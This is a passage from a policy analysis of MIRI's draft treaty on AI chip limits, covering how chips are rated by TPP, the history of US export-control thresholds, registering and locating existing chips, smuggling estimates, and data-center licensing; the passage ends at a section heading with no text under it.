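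When chips are rented, one party has them and another uses them. The 2024 proposal would have required reports from the cloud provider, while a customer who rented 100,000 chips would have had to report only a training run above 10^26 operations. MIRI's draft easily covers large providers, because their buildings are full of chips. It is harder to apply to a customer who rents 15 chips from each of ten small providers and trains one model on all 150. The joint-work test makes this a covered cluster, but each provider sees only a lawful group of 15 and has no way to know about the others. To detect this, small providers would need to identify their customers and report them to someone who can add up the totals, which MIRI's definition does not require.

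A rendering farm produces images for films, often on graphics chips that can also train AI. One with 100 cards, each rated at a third of an H100, has about 33 H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft would cover it, since Scher and colleagues count any chips that someone could configure for AI. The studio might then have to move its cards to a declared facility. That seems harsh for a business that has never trained a model, but an exemption for rendering would be easy to abuse because a studio could switch its cards to training the same day.

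The November 2026 rule exempts one use. Data centers need no license to run commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because the bureau thinks they don't pose the same threat to national security. Film studios have no such exemption. A Chinese retailer could therefore use 1,000 H100s abroad to recommend products, but a provider would need a license to let a Chinese animation studio use the same chips for rendering. The bureau would review the application case by case.

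In a volunteer computing network, people lend their home computers to a shared project, such as simulating how proteins fold. A thousand volunteers with cards rated at a third of an H100 would have about 333 H100-equivalents. Neither of the American reporting texts would apply, because the volunteers have no data center and only slow links, and neither would the November 2026 rule, which is about data centers. Under MIRI's wording, though, the cards are chips "networked to perform workloads together", far above the limit, and would have to be moved into a declared facility within 120 days. MIRI can't have meant this, since the notes to the definition say that it should not make ordinary people break the rules. Limiting the definition to training would exempt the protein project. Volunteers who trained a language model together over their home connections would still be a covered cluster,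 but it would have no owner to register it or building to inspect.

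## Rating chips as consumer hardware improves

MIRI's limit covers chips from every manufacturer, and its draft rates them partly by Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules. TPP works well for chips of the H100's generation but less well for newer ones.

### Turning specifications into one number

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula:

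TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second at its theoretical peak. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the maker's specification sheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Exporters add up the ratings of all the processors in a chip. According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, license applicants must also report the total for every chip in a product.

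An H100 gets the same rating from its 16-bit speed (990 × 16 = 15,840) as from its 8-bit speed (1,980 × 8 = 15,840).

It makes a large difference for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* reproduces the company's specifications:

| Format | Trillion operations per second | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 64,000 | 4.0 |
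| 8-bit, training | 17,500 | 140,000 | 8.8 |
| 4-bit, training | 35,000 | 140,000 | 8.8 |

The export rule rates a chip by the highest total processing performance (TPP) it reaches in any number format. MIRI's definition leaves the format unclear, because it equates an H100 both with 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and with a TPP of 15,840. Three Rubin chips would be lawful by the 16-bit rate, at 12 H100-equivalents, but unlawful by TPP, at 27. The draft should adopt the export rule's method.

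Advertised speeds can also overstate a chip's rating. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 3,352 "AI TOPS" for the company's top gaming card, a 4-bit figure that would rate the card at 0.85 of an H100. But HMC Tech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List* labels the equivalent figure for the laptop version as sparse, meaning it includes operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. The export formula allows only dense figures, which exclude those operations. If the desktop figure is also sparse, as seems very likely, the card's TPP is about 6,700, or 0.42 of an H100.

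The chip rating and the training cap also count low-precision operations differently. TPP gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one, whereas MIRI's training cap counts both in full. A cluster at the limit of 253,440 TPP could do 63,360 trillion 4-bit operations per second. At 50 percent utilization, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in one year, instead of the two years it would take with 8-bit operations. Nvidia lists its Blackwell Ultra chip at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so four of them would stay under the limit and reach 10^24 FLOP in about 13 months at the same utilization. This matters only if 4-bit training produces models about as good as 8-bit training does, but Nvidia is selling Rubin partly on its 4-bit training speed. The authority could either halve the chip limit or count 4-bit operations at half weight under the cap.

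### What a speed rating leaves out

TPP doesn't measure memory, so it understates the capability of old chips that have a lot of it. Rahman compared groups of chips just under MIRI's limit. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with AI chips. Fifty A100s, from the previous generation, have about the same combined speed but 4,000 gigabytes, so they can hold a model about three times as large. Rahman therefore proposes that the limit also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of this memory, whatever its speed.

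The wording of Rahman's test would miss some workstation cards. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of GDDR7 memory, according to Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell*, and the test does not count that type. Thirty-one of these cards fit under the speed limit and hold almost 3,000 gigabytes. Rahman treats the exclusion as an advantage because it spares rendering farms. Counting every kind of memory would cut the allowance to 13 cards, which seems better for a limit this strict, though more film studios would have to register.

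Memory speed also matters, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) therefore allows easier review of chip exports to China only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The TPP formula relies on the highest speed the manufacturer claims, so a manufacturer that wants to stay under a limit has a reason to claim less. The same rule addresses this. Since January 2026, an American laboratory with no financial ties to the parties must test samples from each shipment under the easier policy, and exporters must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. A chip authority could probably manage with one thorough test of each new model, repeated when the maker revises it.

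### How much hardware fits under the limit

The next table converts current and recent hardware to H100-equivalents by highest dense TPP. The figures for the older data-center chips come from Rahman. Those for the gaming cards use half the advertised speeds, and the figure for the RTX PRO 6000 assumes it reaches the 4,000 AI TOPS that Nvidia (2025) gave as the design's peak.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents each | Most that fit within 16 | Their combined memory |
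|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 8.8 | 1 | 288 GB |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 3.8 | 4 | 1,152 GB |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 2.3 | 7 | 1,344 GB |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 17 | 544 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.61 | 26 | 3,328 GB |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 50 | 4,000 GB |
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card | about 0.5 | 31 | 2,976 GB |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 0.42 | 37 | 1,184 GB |
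| RTX 4090 gaming card | 0.33 | 47 | 1,128 GB |
| RTX 5090 laptop (150 watts) | 0.23 | 70 | 1,680 GB |

MIRI's limit allowed two standard eight-chip servers when the H100 was the usual AI chip, but it does not allow even one eight-chip Blackwell server. Each Blackwell chip does about 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, so eight equal 18.2 H100s in computing power. An owner could comply by removing one chip, since seven equal 15.9 H100s. Someone replacing a Blackwell server with Rubin chips could keep only one Rubin chip.

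Desktop AI machines are also getting close to the limit. Nvidia's deskside DGX Station contains one Blackwell Ultra chip and would count as up to 3.8 H100-equivalents. A small company could own four, but a fifth in the same building would make them a covered cluster. Nvidia also sells a board that joins two Rubin chips, and one such board exceeds the limit by itself at 17.7 H100-equivalents.

Gaming cards are much further from the limit. It would take 38 of the best ones to exceed it, so MIRI is right that almost no household would do so today.

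### How US limits on computers kept rising

In the 1990s, as computers improved, the United States required exporters to get a license to ship computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, Russia and India. Regulators measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

The threshold for civilian buyers in those countries rose from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions and a nearly thousandfold increase since 1993.

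By 1999, ordinary computers were catching up with export limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reported that a single AMD Athlon, a desktop chip on sale that year, reached 2,130 MTOPS, above the limit of 2,000 for military buyers in China and Russia. A machine with eight Intel processors reached about 9,000, above the civilian limit of 7,000 that had applied until that July.

The president's 1999 report to Congress raised the limits because faster computers had become too widely available to control, even though it concluded that computers of any speed could have significant military uses. GAO could not judge whether the new limits were appropriate because the report did not define its key terms. In August 2000 the government set the limit of 28,000 slightly above the speed of an eight-processor machine that the industry expected to sell the following year.

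By then, buyers could link readily available computers into a cluster instead of buying a single fast machine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, and concluded that licensing individual machines was ineffective. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* described clusters of ordinary personal computers as high-performance computers, although the export limits still applied to single machines.

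Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that building a cluster was easier than running it, because without commercial software people had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. In 2001 the Defense Department concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine, while the State Department thought that clusters had made the limits unenforceable. Much of the software that was missing in 2000 is now free and standard in AI training, so the State Department's view is the better guide for a chip limit. MIRI's draft avoids the original mistake by counting all the chips in a cluster together.

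The forecasts behind the increases were unreliable too. The government justified the 190,000 limit by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that were supposed to make them and found that only one did. The prediction came from the industry, and the revision began with a letter from a computer exporters' group. The Commerce Department, which administered the controls, did no formal study of what foreign companies could supply. GAO criticized the reasons for the changes again in *Export Controls* (2001) and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

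In 2006 the government also replaced the unit. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that a rating based on 64-bit arithmetic would remove the "inflation" caused by short numbers and better identify the machines with the most important military uses. By 2023, when the bureau adopted TPP, AI had made fast arithmetic on short numbers the ability that mattered most, and TPP counts it in full. A chip agreement therefore needs a way to change the formula as well as the limit, and a rule against quietly loosening the limit by changing the formula.

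### Gaming cards under AI chip controls

Some ordinary hardware already falls under the newer controls on AI chips. Under the 2025 text, the strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800, about 0.3 times that of an H100. It also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have enough computing power per square millimeter of silicon.

Chips rated below 4,800 are exempt if their makers do not design or market them for data centers. At 4,800 or more, a gaming card is controlled like an AI chip, though exporters can sometimes use license exceptions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*, the RTX 4090 does 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the RTX 5090 does 1,676 trillion. Halving these figures to exclude sparsity and multiplying by 8 bits gives ratings of about 5,300 and 6,700, both above the threshold.

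Nvidia responded to the 2023 version of the rule by making the RTX 4090 D, a slower card for China with a rating just below 4,800. This shows that manufacturers can design a consumer product to fit a limit and will set its rating as close to the limit as they can.

The bureau promised in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to keep reviewing the controls, including parameters that might need to change over time. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to export chips rated below 21,000 TPP, more than four times the 4,800 line, to China and began deciding case by case. As in the 1990s, the rules became looser within a few years. The bureau gave American leadership in AI as the reason, whereas officials in the 1990s had argued that fast computers were too common to control.

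### When a household machine would reach the limit

The RTX 5090, released in early 2025, is 27 percent faster on 8-bit numbers than the RTX 4090, released in late 2022. That is an improvement of about 11 percent a year. A consumer card would have to be 38 times as fast as the RTX 5090 to reach 16 H100-equivalents. In a home computer with four cards, which is possible but unusual, each would have to be nine times as fast.

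Other rates are plausible. If makers competed harder on AI performance, consumer chips might improve by 1.37× a year, the rate at which computing speed per dollar has grown. Data-center chips have improved faster, by about 1.7× a year in TPP from the H100 to Rubin.

| Yearly improvement | One top gaming card reaches 16 H100-equivalents | Four cards reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06× (Rahman's assumption for a halt) | 2080s | 2060s |
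| 1.11× (RTX 4090 to RTX 5090) | 2059 | 2046 |
| 1.37× (computing speed per dollar) | 2036 | 2032 |
| 1.7× (H100 to Rubin) | 2031 | 2029 |

The slow rates look more likely for gaming cards. KitGuru's *Nvidia RTX 60 series Rubin expected to release in 2H 2027* reports a leaker's claim that the next generation will arrive in the second half of 2027, and Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX 60-series GPUs* mentions rumors of a 40 percent gain in gaming performance. If AI speed rose by as much, it would grow about 13 percent a year. The main risk to this projection is a change in chip design. Nvidia's Rubin data-center chip trains more than four times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while current gaming cards are only twice as fast in 8-bit. A gaming card that matched Rubin's ratio would move about seven years ahead of this schedule in a single generation.

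The capacity of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If computing speed per dollar keeps growing 1.37× a year, the same capacity will cost $50,000 in about 2032 and $5,000, the price of an expensive gaming computer, in about 2040. Small companies would therefore reach the limit well before households.

### Choosing how the limit should change

Counting chips of any generation, instead of their combined speed, would be the worst choice. Sixteen Rubin chips equal 141 H100-equivalents, and at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 83 days. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by tying their example of eight GPUs to the best GPU models of 2024.

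Apart from the problem with 4-bit numbers, a limit set at a fixed number of H100-equivalents keeps the time needed to reach the training cap roughly constant, whichever chips a violator buys. More ordinary equipment will exceed the limit every year, which is a burden, but the equipment is no less dangerous for being common. The 1990s limits rose because officials treated availability as a reason to give up control. That made some sense when the aim was to slow down rivals' weapons programs, but it makes much less sense if MIRI is right that one violation could be catastrophic.

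Periodic review has a poor record. Computer companies stood to gain from higher limits and supplied the forecasts the government relied on, while agencies repeatedly failed to do the security studies that auditors and Congress asked for. A chip authority could do better by requiring anyone who proposes a higher limit to recalculate it from the training cap, and by considering only products already on sale. A faster gaming card would then not by itself be a reason to raise the limit.

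Exempting products by type would protect gamers, but the American test depends partly on how a company markets a chip. Under a blanket exemption for gaming cards, someone could put 1,000 RTX 5090s in a warehouse and, at 50 percent utilization, reach 10^24 FLOP in four weeks. Slow links between the cards would lengthen the run, though probably not enough to make the exemption safe. A better rule would exempt a single household machine with up to four gaming cards and count everything beyond that. Four RTX 5090s would need about 19 years to reach the Strict Threshold, although they could reach the lower post-training limit in less than two.

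Lowering the limit on a schedule would keep up with better algorithms, but a single gaming card would soon exceed the limit. If gaming cards improved at their recent pace, this would take about three years with a limit that fell by a factor of 3 each year, and about seven years with the factor of 1.5 that Rahman's assumptions for a halt imply. The authority would then have to either license gaming computers or stop lowering the limit.

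Governments could postpone that choice by banning public sales of any card rated above one H100-equivalent, with a matching limit on memory. If gaming cards keep improving at the recent pace, none would reach that speed until about 2033, and the RTX 4090 D suggests that manufacturers could comply without leaving the market. Governments would enforce the limits on the few companies that design fast graphics chips. However, the limits would not cover cards already sold, and a determined buyer could still collect many slower ones.

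## Finding and registering the chips that already exist

Companies, governments and individuals already own about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips, and a chip limit can't do much until the authorities know who has them and where. Article V of MIRI's draft sets out the legal duties, and an appendix covers how governments would track the chips down. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the limit gets lower. Tracking new chips as they leave a few factories and monitoring chips in known buildings both stay feasible at much lower limits.

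### What goes into the register

Each government would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every covered cluster in its territory, get it into a declared facility and send a register to the CTB, the agreement's permanent staff. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnect that links them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days.

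The register is updated only every 90 days. At MIRI's assumed speed, 130 H100s that left a site the day after an update could reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP before the next update was due. The register is therefore useful only alongside inspectors and cameras at the sites.

Governments would also have to tell the CTB at least 14 days before any AI chips move, even within one country, and wait for its approval. Inspectors could watch the move. If the chips crossed a border, both governments would agree with the CTB on the route and on who holds the chips along the way. In an emergency, an owner could move chips first and the CTB would check afterward.

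A broken chip would count as a working one until the CTB certified its destruction. Owners would need supervision to destroy chips and permission to sell parts from them. Otherwise, someone could write off 100 chips, repair them and own an unrecorded cluster. If chips last about five years, the CTB would have to account for roughly four million H100-equivalents retired from today's stock each year.

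In principle, serial numbers would let the CTB check the register against manufacturers' records. Every chip a manufacturer has sold should be in the register, on a destruction certificate or in a lawful group of 16 or fewer. But the draft does not require small owners to register, so an unaccounted-for chip could belong to a university lab or a smuggler. A one-time declaration of serial numbers by small owners, with no inspection, would make chips much easier to account for, but it would also create paperwork for people who have done nothing wrong.

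### The timetable

Under the appendix's plan, governments would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could do the most damage. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centers to stop anyone removing chips, and aircraft would watch for suspicious activity. Everyone with a cluster above the limit would have to report it to their own government.

Over the next ten days, investigators would go through the sales records of server makers and interview people who build and maintain data centers. By day 100, they would be investigating startups and research organizations. Owners would by then be moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into larger sites, and international inspectors would accompany the major transfers. The search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips would take up to two years.

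The next table compares these deadlines with how fast the clusters could train at the same speed.

| Deadline | Clusters to bring under monitoring (H100-equivalents) | Time the smallest would need to reach 10^24 FLOP | What the largest could do before the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | 28 hours | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP with 100,000 chips |
| Day 10 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 12 days | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
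| Day 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 117 days | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Year 2 | 16 to 100 | 2 years | 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its group could reach the Strict Threshold, but by then the largest could have passed it several times over. The authorities would expect to find an unreported 900-chip cluster by day 100, but it could reach the threshold in only 13 days. Grouping clusters into narrower size ranges would help, as would sending investigators to suspected 900-chip clusters well before 100-chip ones.

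The two-year search also conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find everything. Under a literal reading, a government that failed to find a hidden 50-chip cluster by day 121 would have broken the agreement, however hard it had looked. The simplest fix would be to give owners 120 days to report and the authorities two years to find those who didn't.

Scher and colleagues concede that working in stages gives governments more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers. They want governments to start the search before the agreement takes effect and to be tracking clusters of more than 1,000 chips by then. This seems essential, because anyone planning to cheat would have had the whole negotiation to prepare.

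### What gives a cluster away

A large data center is visible because it has to get rid of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Buildings that small rarely need large cooling towers, so one that has them stands out in satellite images. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that on the roof of a hospital or hotel. A facility with 100 chips fits inside a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

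They also cite a test of a program that looks for data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a tiny sample, but the result fits the reasoning about cooling.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same rate. AI chips draw a steady load day and night, which is unusual for an office but normal for a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. A site with 100 chips uses about as much power as a mid-size business, and power companies have millions of customers that size. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates power use by multiplying each chip's rated power by about two to account for the rest of the server, then by 1.1 for cooling and losses. By that formula, 16 H100s draw about 25 kilowatts.

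| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Tools that Scher and colleagues rate as very useful to domestic authorities | What an outsider would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and above | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews | Large cooling plant, heavy power use |
| 1,000 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, interviews | Chillers like a hospital's |
| 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, interviews, payments for handing over chips, sting operations, watching the black market | Ordinary air conditioning |
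| 16 | Owners' reports, payments, sting operations, watching the black market | Almost nothing |

The tools in the last row would all miss a firm that bought 40 chips lawfully in 2025 and stayed silent. Reports and payments rely on owners who are willing to cooperate, while sting operations and black-market surveillance catch people who are buying or selling. Sales records could reveal such a firm, but Scher and colleagues rate both sales records and informants as only somewhat useful to domestic authorities at this size. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, proposed paying informants a share of the fines for export violations, and a chip authority could use the same incentive.

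Anyone inside a building can see whether it contains server racks, so an inspection would confirm or rule out a suspected site. But inspectors first need a list of addresses, and there is no good way to compile one from outside for sites with fewer than 100 chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure depends on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that an owner who tried to hide a site might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

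### How well anyone can trace chips today

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI, which has compiled the most detailed public records, had located the buildings that hold about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. It had identified the companies that owned 15.7 million of the total, and it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these and leave about a million without a known owner.

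These figures are still rough. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its estimate for other owners, and it removed about a million H100-equivalents from the total. The error was as large as the number of chips that might be missing. Governments should be able to make considerably better estimates, because they could demand records that Epoch AI cannot see.

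Less is known about small clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes about 500 systems, but includes a system only if, when it started running, it had at least 1 percent of the leading system's performance. In March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100s. The dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the capacity that meets this definition. It includes 20 to 37 percent of all H100s, but less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and about 2 percent of the chips Nvidia designed for sale in China.

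Scher and colleagues fitted a curve to this data, assuming that a few very large clusters hold most of the chips, and concluded, probably correctly, that governments could register most chips quickly. But the clusters in the data are all much larger than 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, so the curve can't show how many clusters of that size exist. If a tenth of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents belonging to small or unknown owners were in clusters of about 50, investigators would have to find some 6,700 clusters.

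The two governments in charge of MIRI's agreement would have more than four-fifths of AI computing capacity on their own territory, which would make it easier to find. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 percent of the capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Much of it is also new, and recent sales should be the easiest to trace. The capacity that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, and at that rate some 60 percent of all capacity is less than a year old. The same growth means that a year's delay would more than double the capacity to register.

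### Smuggled chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved many there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents (with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's computing capacity.

The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the allegations in indictments and news investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false claims and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one probably sells, which gives about 700,000. The results are reassuringly close, but the first depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. That guess is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate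 fraud, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

Other evidence suggests a similar scale. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

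US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers containing AI chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment alleges that the front company had no room to store or use what it ordered. The notice and receipt rules in Article V would probably have exposed such a diversion, because an inspector at the delivery address would have found too few servers.

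The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 when it cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved in court where the other 50,000, more than a third of the total, went. A register would require the same kind of count on a larger scale, and this case shows that a seller can do one without new technology if the buyer lets it in.

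The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access also requires new licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the department considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Licenses may slow the trade, but they won't recover chips already shipped.

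How much smuggling matters to a chip limit depends on whether the Chinese government wants to register the chips or hide them. Selling restricted American chips is not illegal in China, and many dealers advertise openly, so a government that wanted to register the chips could find a lot of them. If it wanted to hide a secret project instead, smuggled chips would be ideal, since American sales records would list them under someone else's name. The United States could not tell from its own records which of these was happening.

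### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Chips would be much easier to find and register if they could prove where they were. In the method that Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send messages to a chip and time its replies, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers from the server. A cheater can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. However, someone who extracted the key could answer from a different place, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main security problem.

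Scher and colleagues propose adding location tracking to existing chips through updates that owners want for other reasons, such as security patches. Owners could refuse the updates, and the researchers do not expect current chips to withstand a determined government. They treat tracking as an extra check that works mainly against individuals and smugglers.

A chip's reply time can show that it is in Malaysia rather than China, but not whether 20 other chips are in the same room. This makes location checks much better for enforcing export controls than for finding clusters. Scher and Thiergart count the imprecision as an advantage because it reveals less about the owner.

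The US may soon require exporters to protect advanced chips with a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to impose this requirement, as part of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text in December 2026. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

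That version lets the department choose among mechanisms, including location signals and periodic audits. Rehman objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice, since an owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. The bill applies only to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it would leave out the large majority of chips, which are in the United States. The bill would help build the technology for a register but would not create the register itself.

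The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both positions may be right, because a check that catches most smugglers is much easier to build than one a government can't defeat.

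### How much could stay hidden

Outside researchers might never trace about a million H100-equivalents. If governments could find the owners of three-quarters of them, about 250,000 would stay off the register. If governments found none of the owners, and China also concealed the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers brought in, about 1.7 million would be unregistered, or fewer if the two groups overlap. These rough estimates are between 1 and 8 percent of the world's stock.

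What these chips could do depends on how many someone gathers in one place. The table shows how long it would take, at MIRI's assumed speed, to reach the Strict Threshold and to repeat Grok 4's training run.

| H100-equivalents gathered together | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to match Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 6 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
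| 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 160 years |

Nobody could hide a million chips in one place, because they would need about 1.6 gigawatts, more than the New Carlisle site was using in mid-2026. A site with a few thousand chips is the realistic worry, since satellites would probably miss it. It could exceed the Strict Threshold in days, though it would need years to match the largest existing models with today's algorithms.

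A register that covered 99 percent of the world's chips would still leave 250,000 H100-equivalents unregistered. At the low end, 32 chips could reach the threshold in a year, so the unregistered chips would be enough for nearly 8,000 clusters of that size. Almost none of the owners would try to reach the threshold, but the agreement is meant to prevent every violation.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments track every new chip from the factory, they need to find hidden ones only once. The hidden stock would then shrink as chips failed, and after several years most of it would be gone. In the meantime, the hidden chips could still be used for harmful training, since a two-year run fits easily within a chip's working life.

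### Precedents from arms control

Arms control treaties often begin with an inventory. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, the parties listed their capital ships and tonnage and agreed to tell one another when they replaced one. Under the START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement, and carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

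These are good precedents for registering large data centers but weaker ones for small clusters, which are far more numerous and mostly privately owned. The United States extended the chemical weapons rules to its own companies through a 1998 law, so private ownership is not in itself a legal barrier. The greater difficulty is that 50 chips are much easier to hide than a warship or a missile silo.

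Scher and colleagues also support starting with the large clusters by citing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. The treaty is at least as good an argument for a higher limit, since the governments banned only what they could detect. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, would start licensing at computing speeds equal to about 100 and 1,000 H100s. The higher threshold is at least within the range where sales records and interviews work fairly well.

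An inventory of chips would also serve as a list of targets. MIRI says that concentrating chips in known places would make them easier to disable if a government broke the agreement. The American and Soviet governments accepted a similar risk under START, but each had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. A government that depended on AI for its economy or its defense might be less willing to disclose where its chips are.

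### Privacy and state power

Critics worry that an agreement of this kind would help authoritarian governments, and Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the powers they propose, which include tracking individual researchers as well as chips. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence with little public oversight, which might give one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. New powers could come with narrow legal limits, public reporting and shared control among several countries.

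This comparison will convince people who think superintelligence is close. Anyone else will see it as accepting a definite increase in state power to avoid a speculative one. Existing surveillance is also a weak justification, since many people object to it.

The objection also depends on where governments set the limit, which the reply doesn't address. A satellite can find 10,000 chips without anyone entering a building or reading a private record. To find 50 chips, the authorities would have to search years of sales records, question technicians, pose as buyers and encourage people to report their employers. MIRI suggests that leaders could present such reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. Most owners who came under suspicion would be small firms and university labs with ordinary uses for their chips. A limit of 1,000 would require much less investigation but would be far too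 high to enforce MIRI's training cap.

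## Licensing large data centers as the exception

Clusters above the chip limit probably hold the great majority of the world's AI computing capacity, and MIRI's draft would let them keep operating in declared facilities that inspectors can enter. Enforcing the training cap depends mostly on overseeing these facilities. In a table by Scher and colleagues, 100,000 H100-equivalents reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A limit on small holdings does not slow a site of that size, so the cap holds there only if inspectors know what the chips are computing.

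### Conditions for staying open

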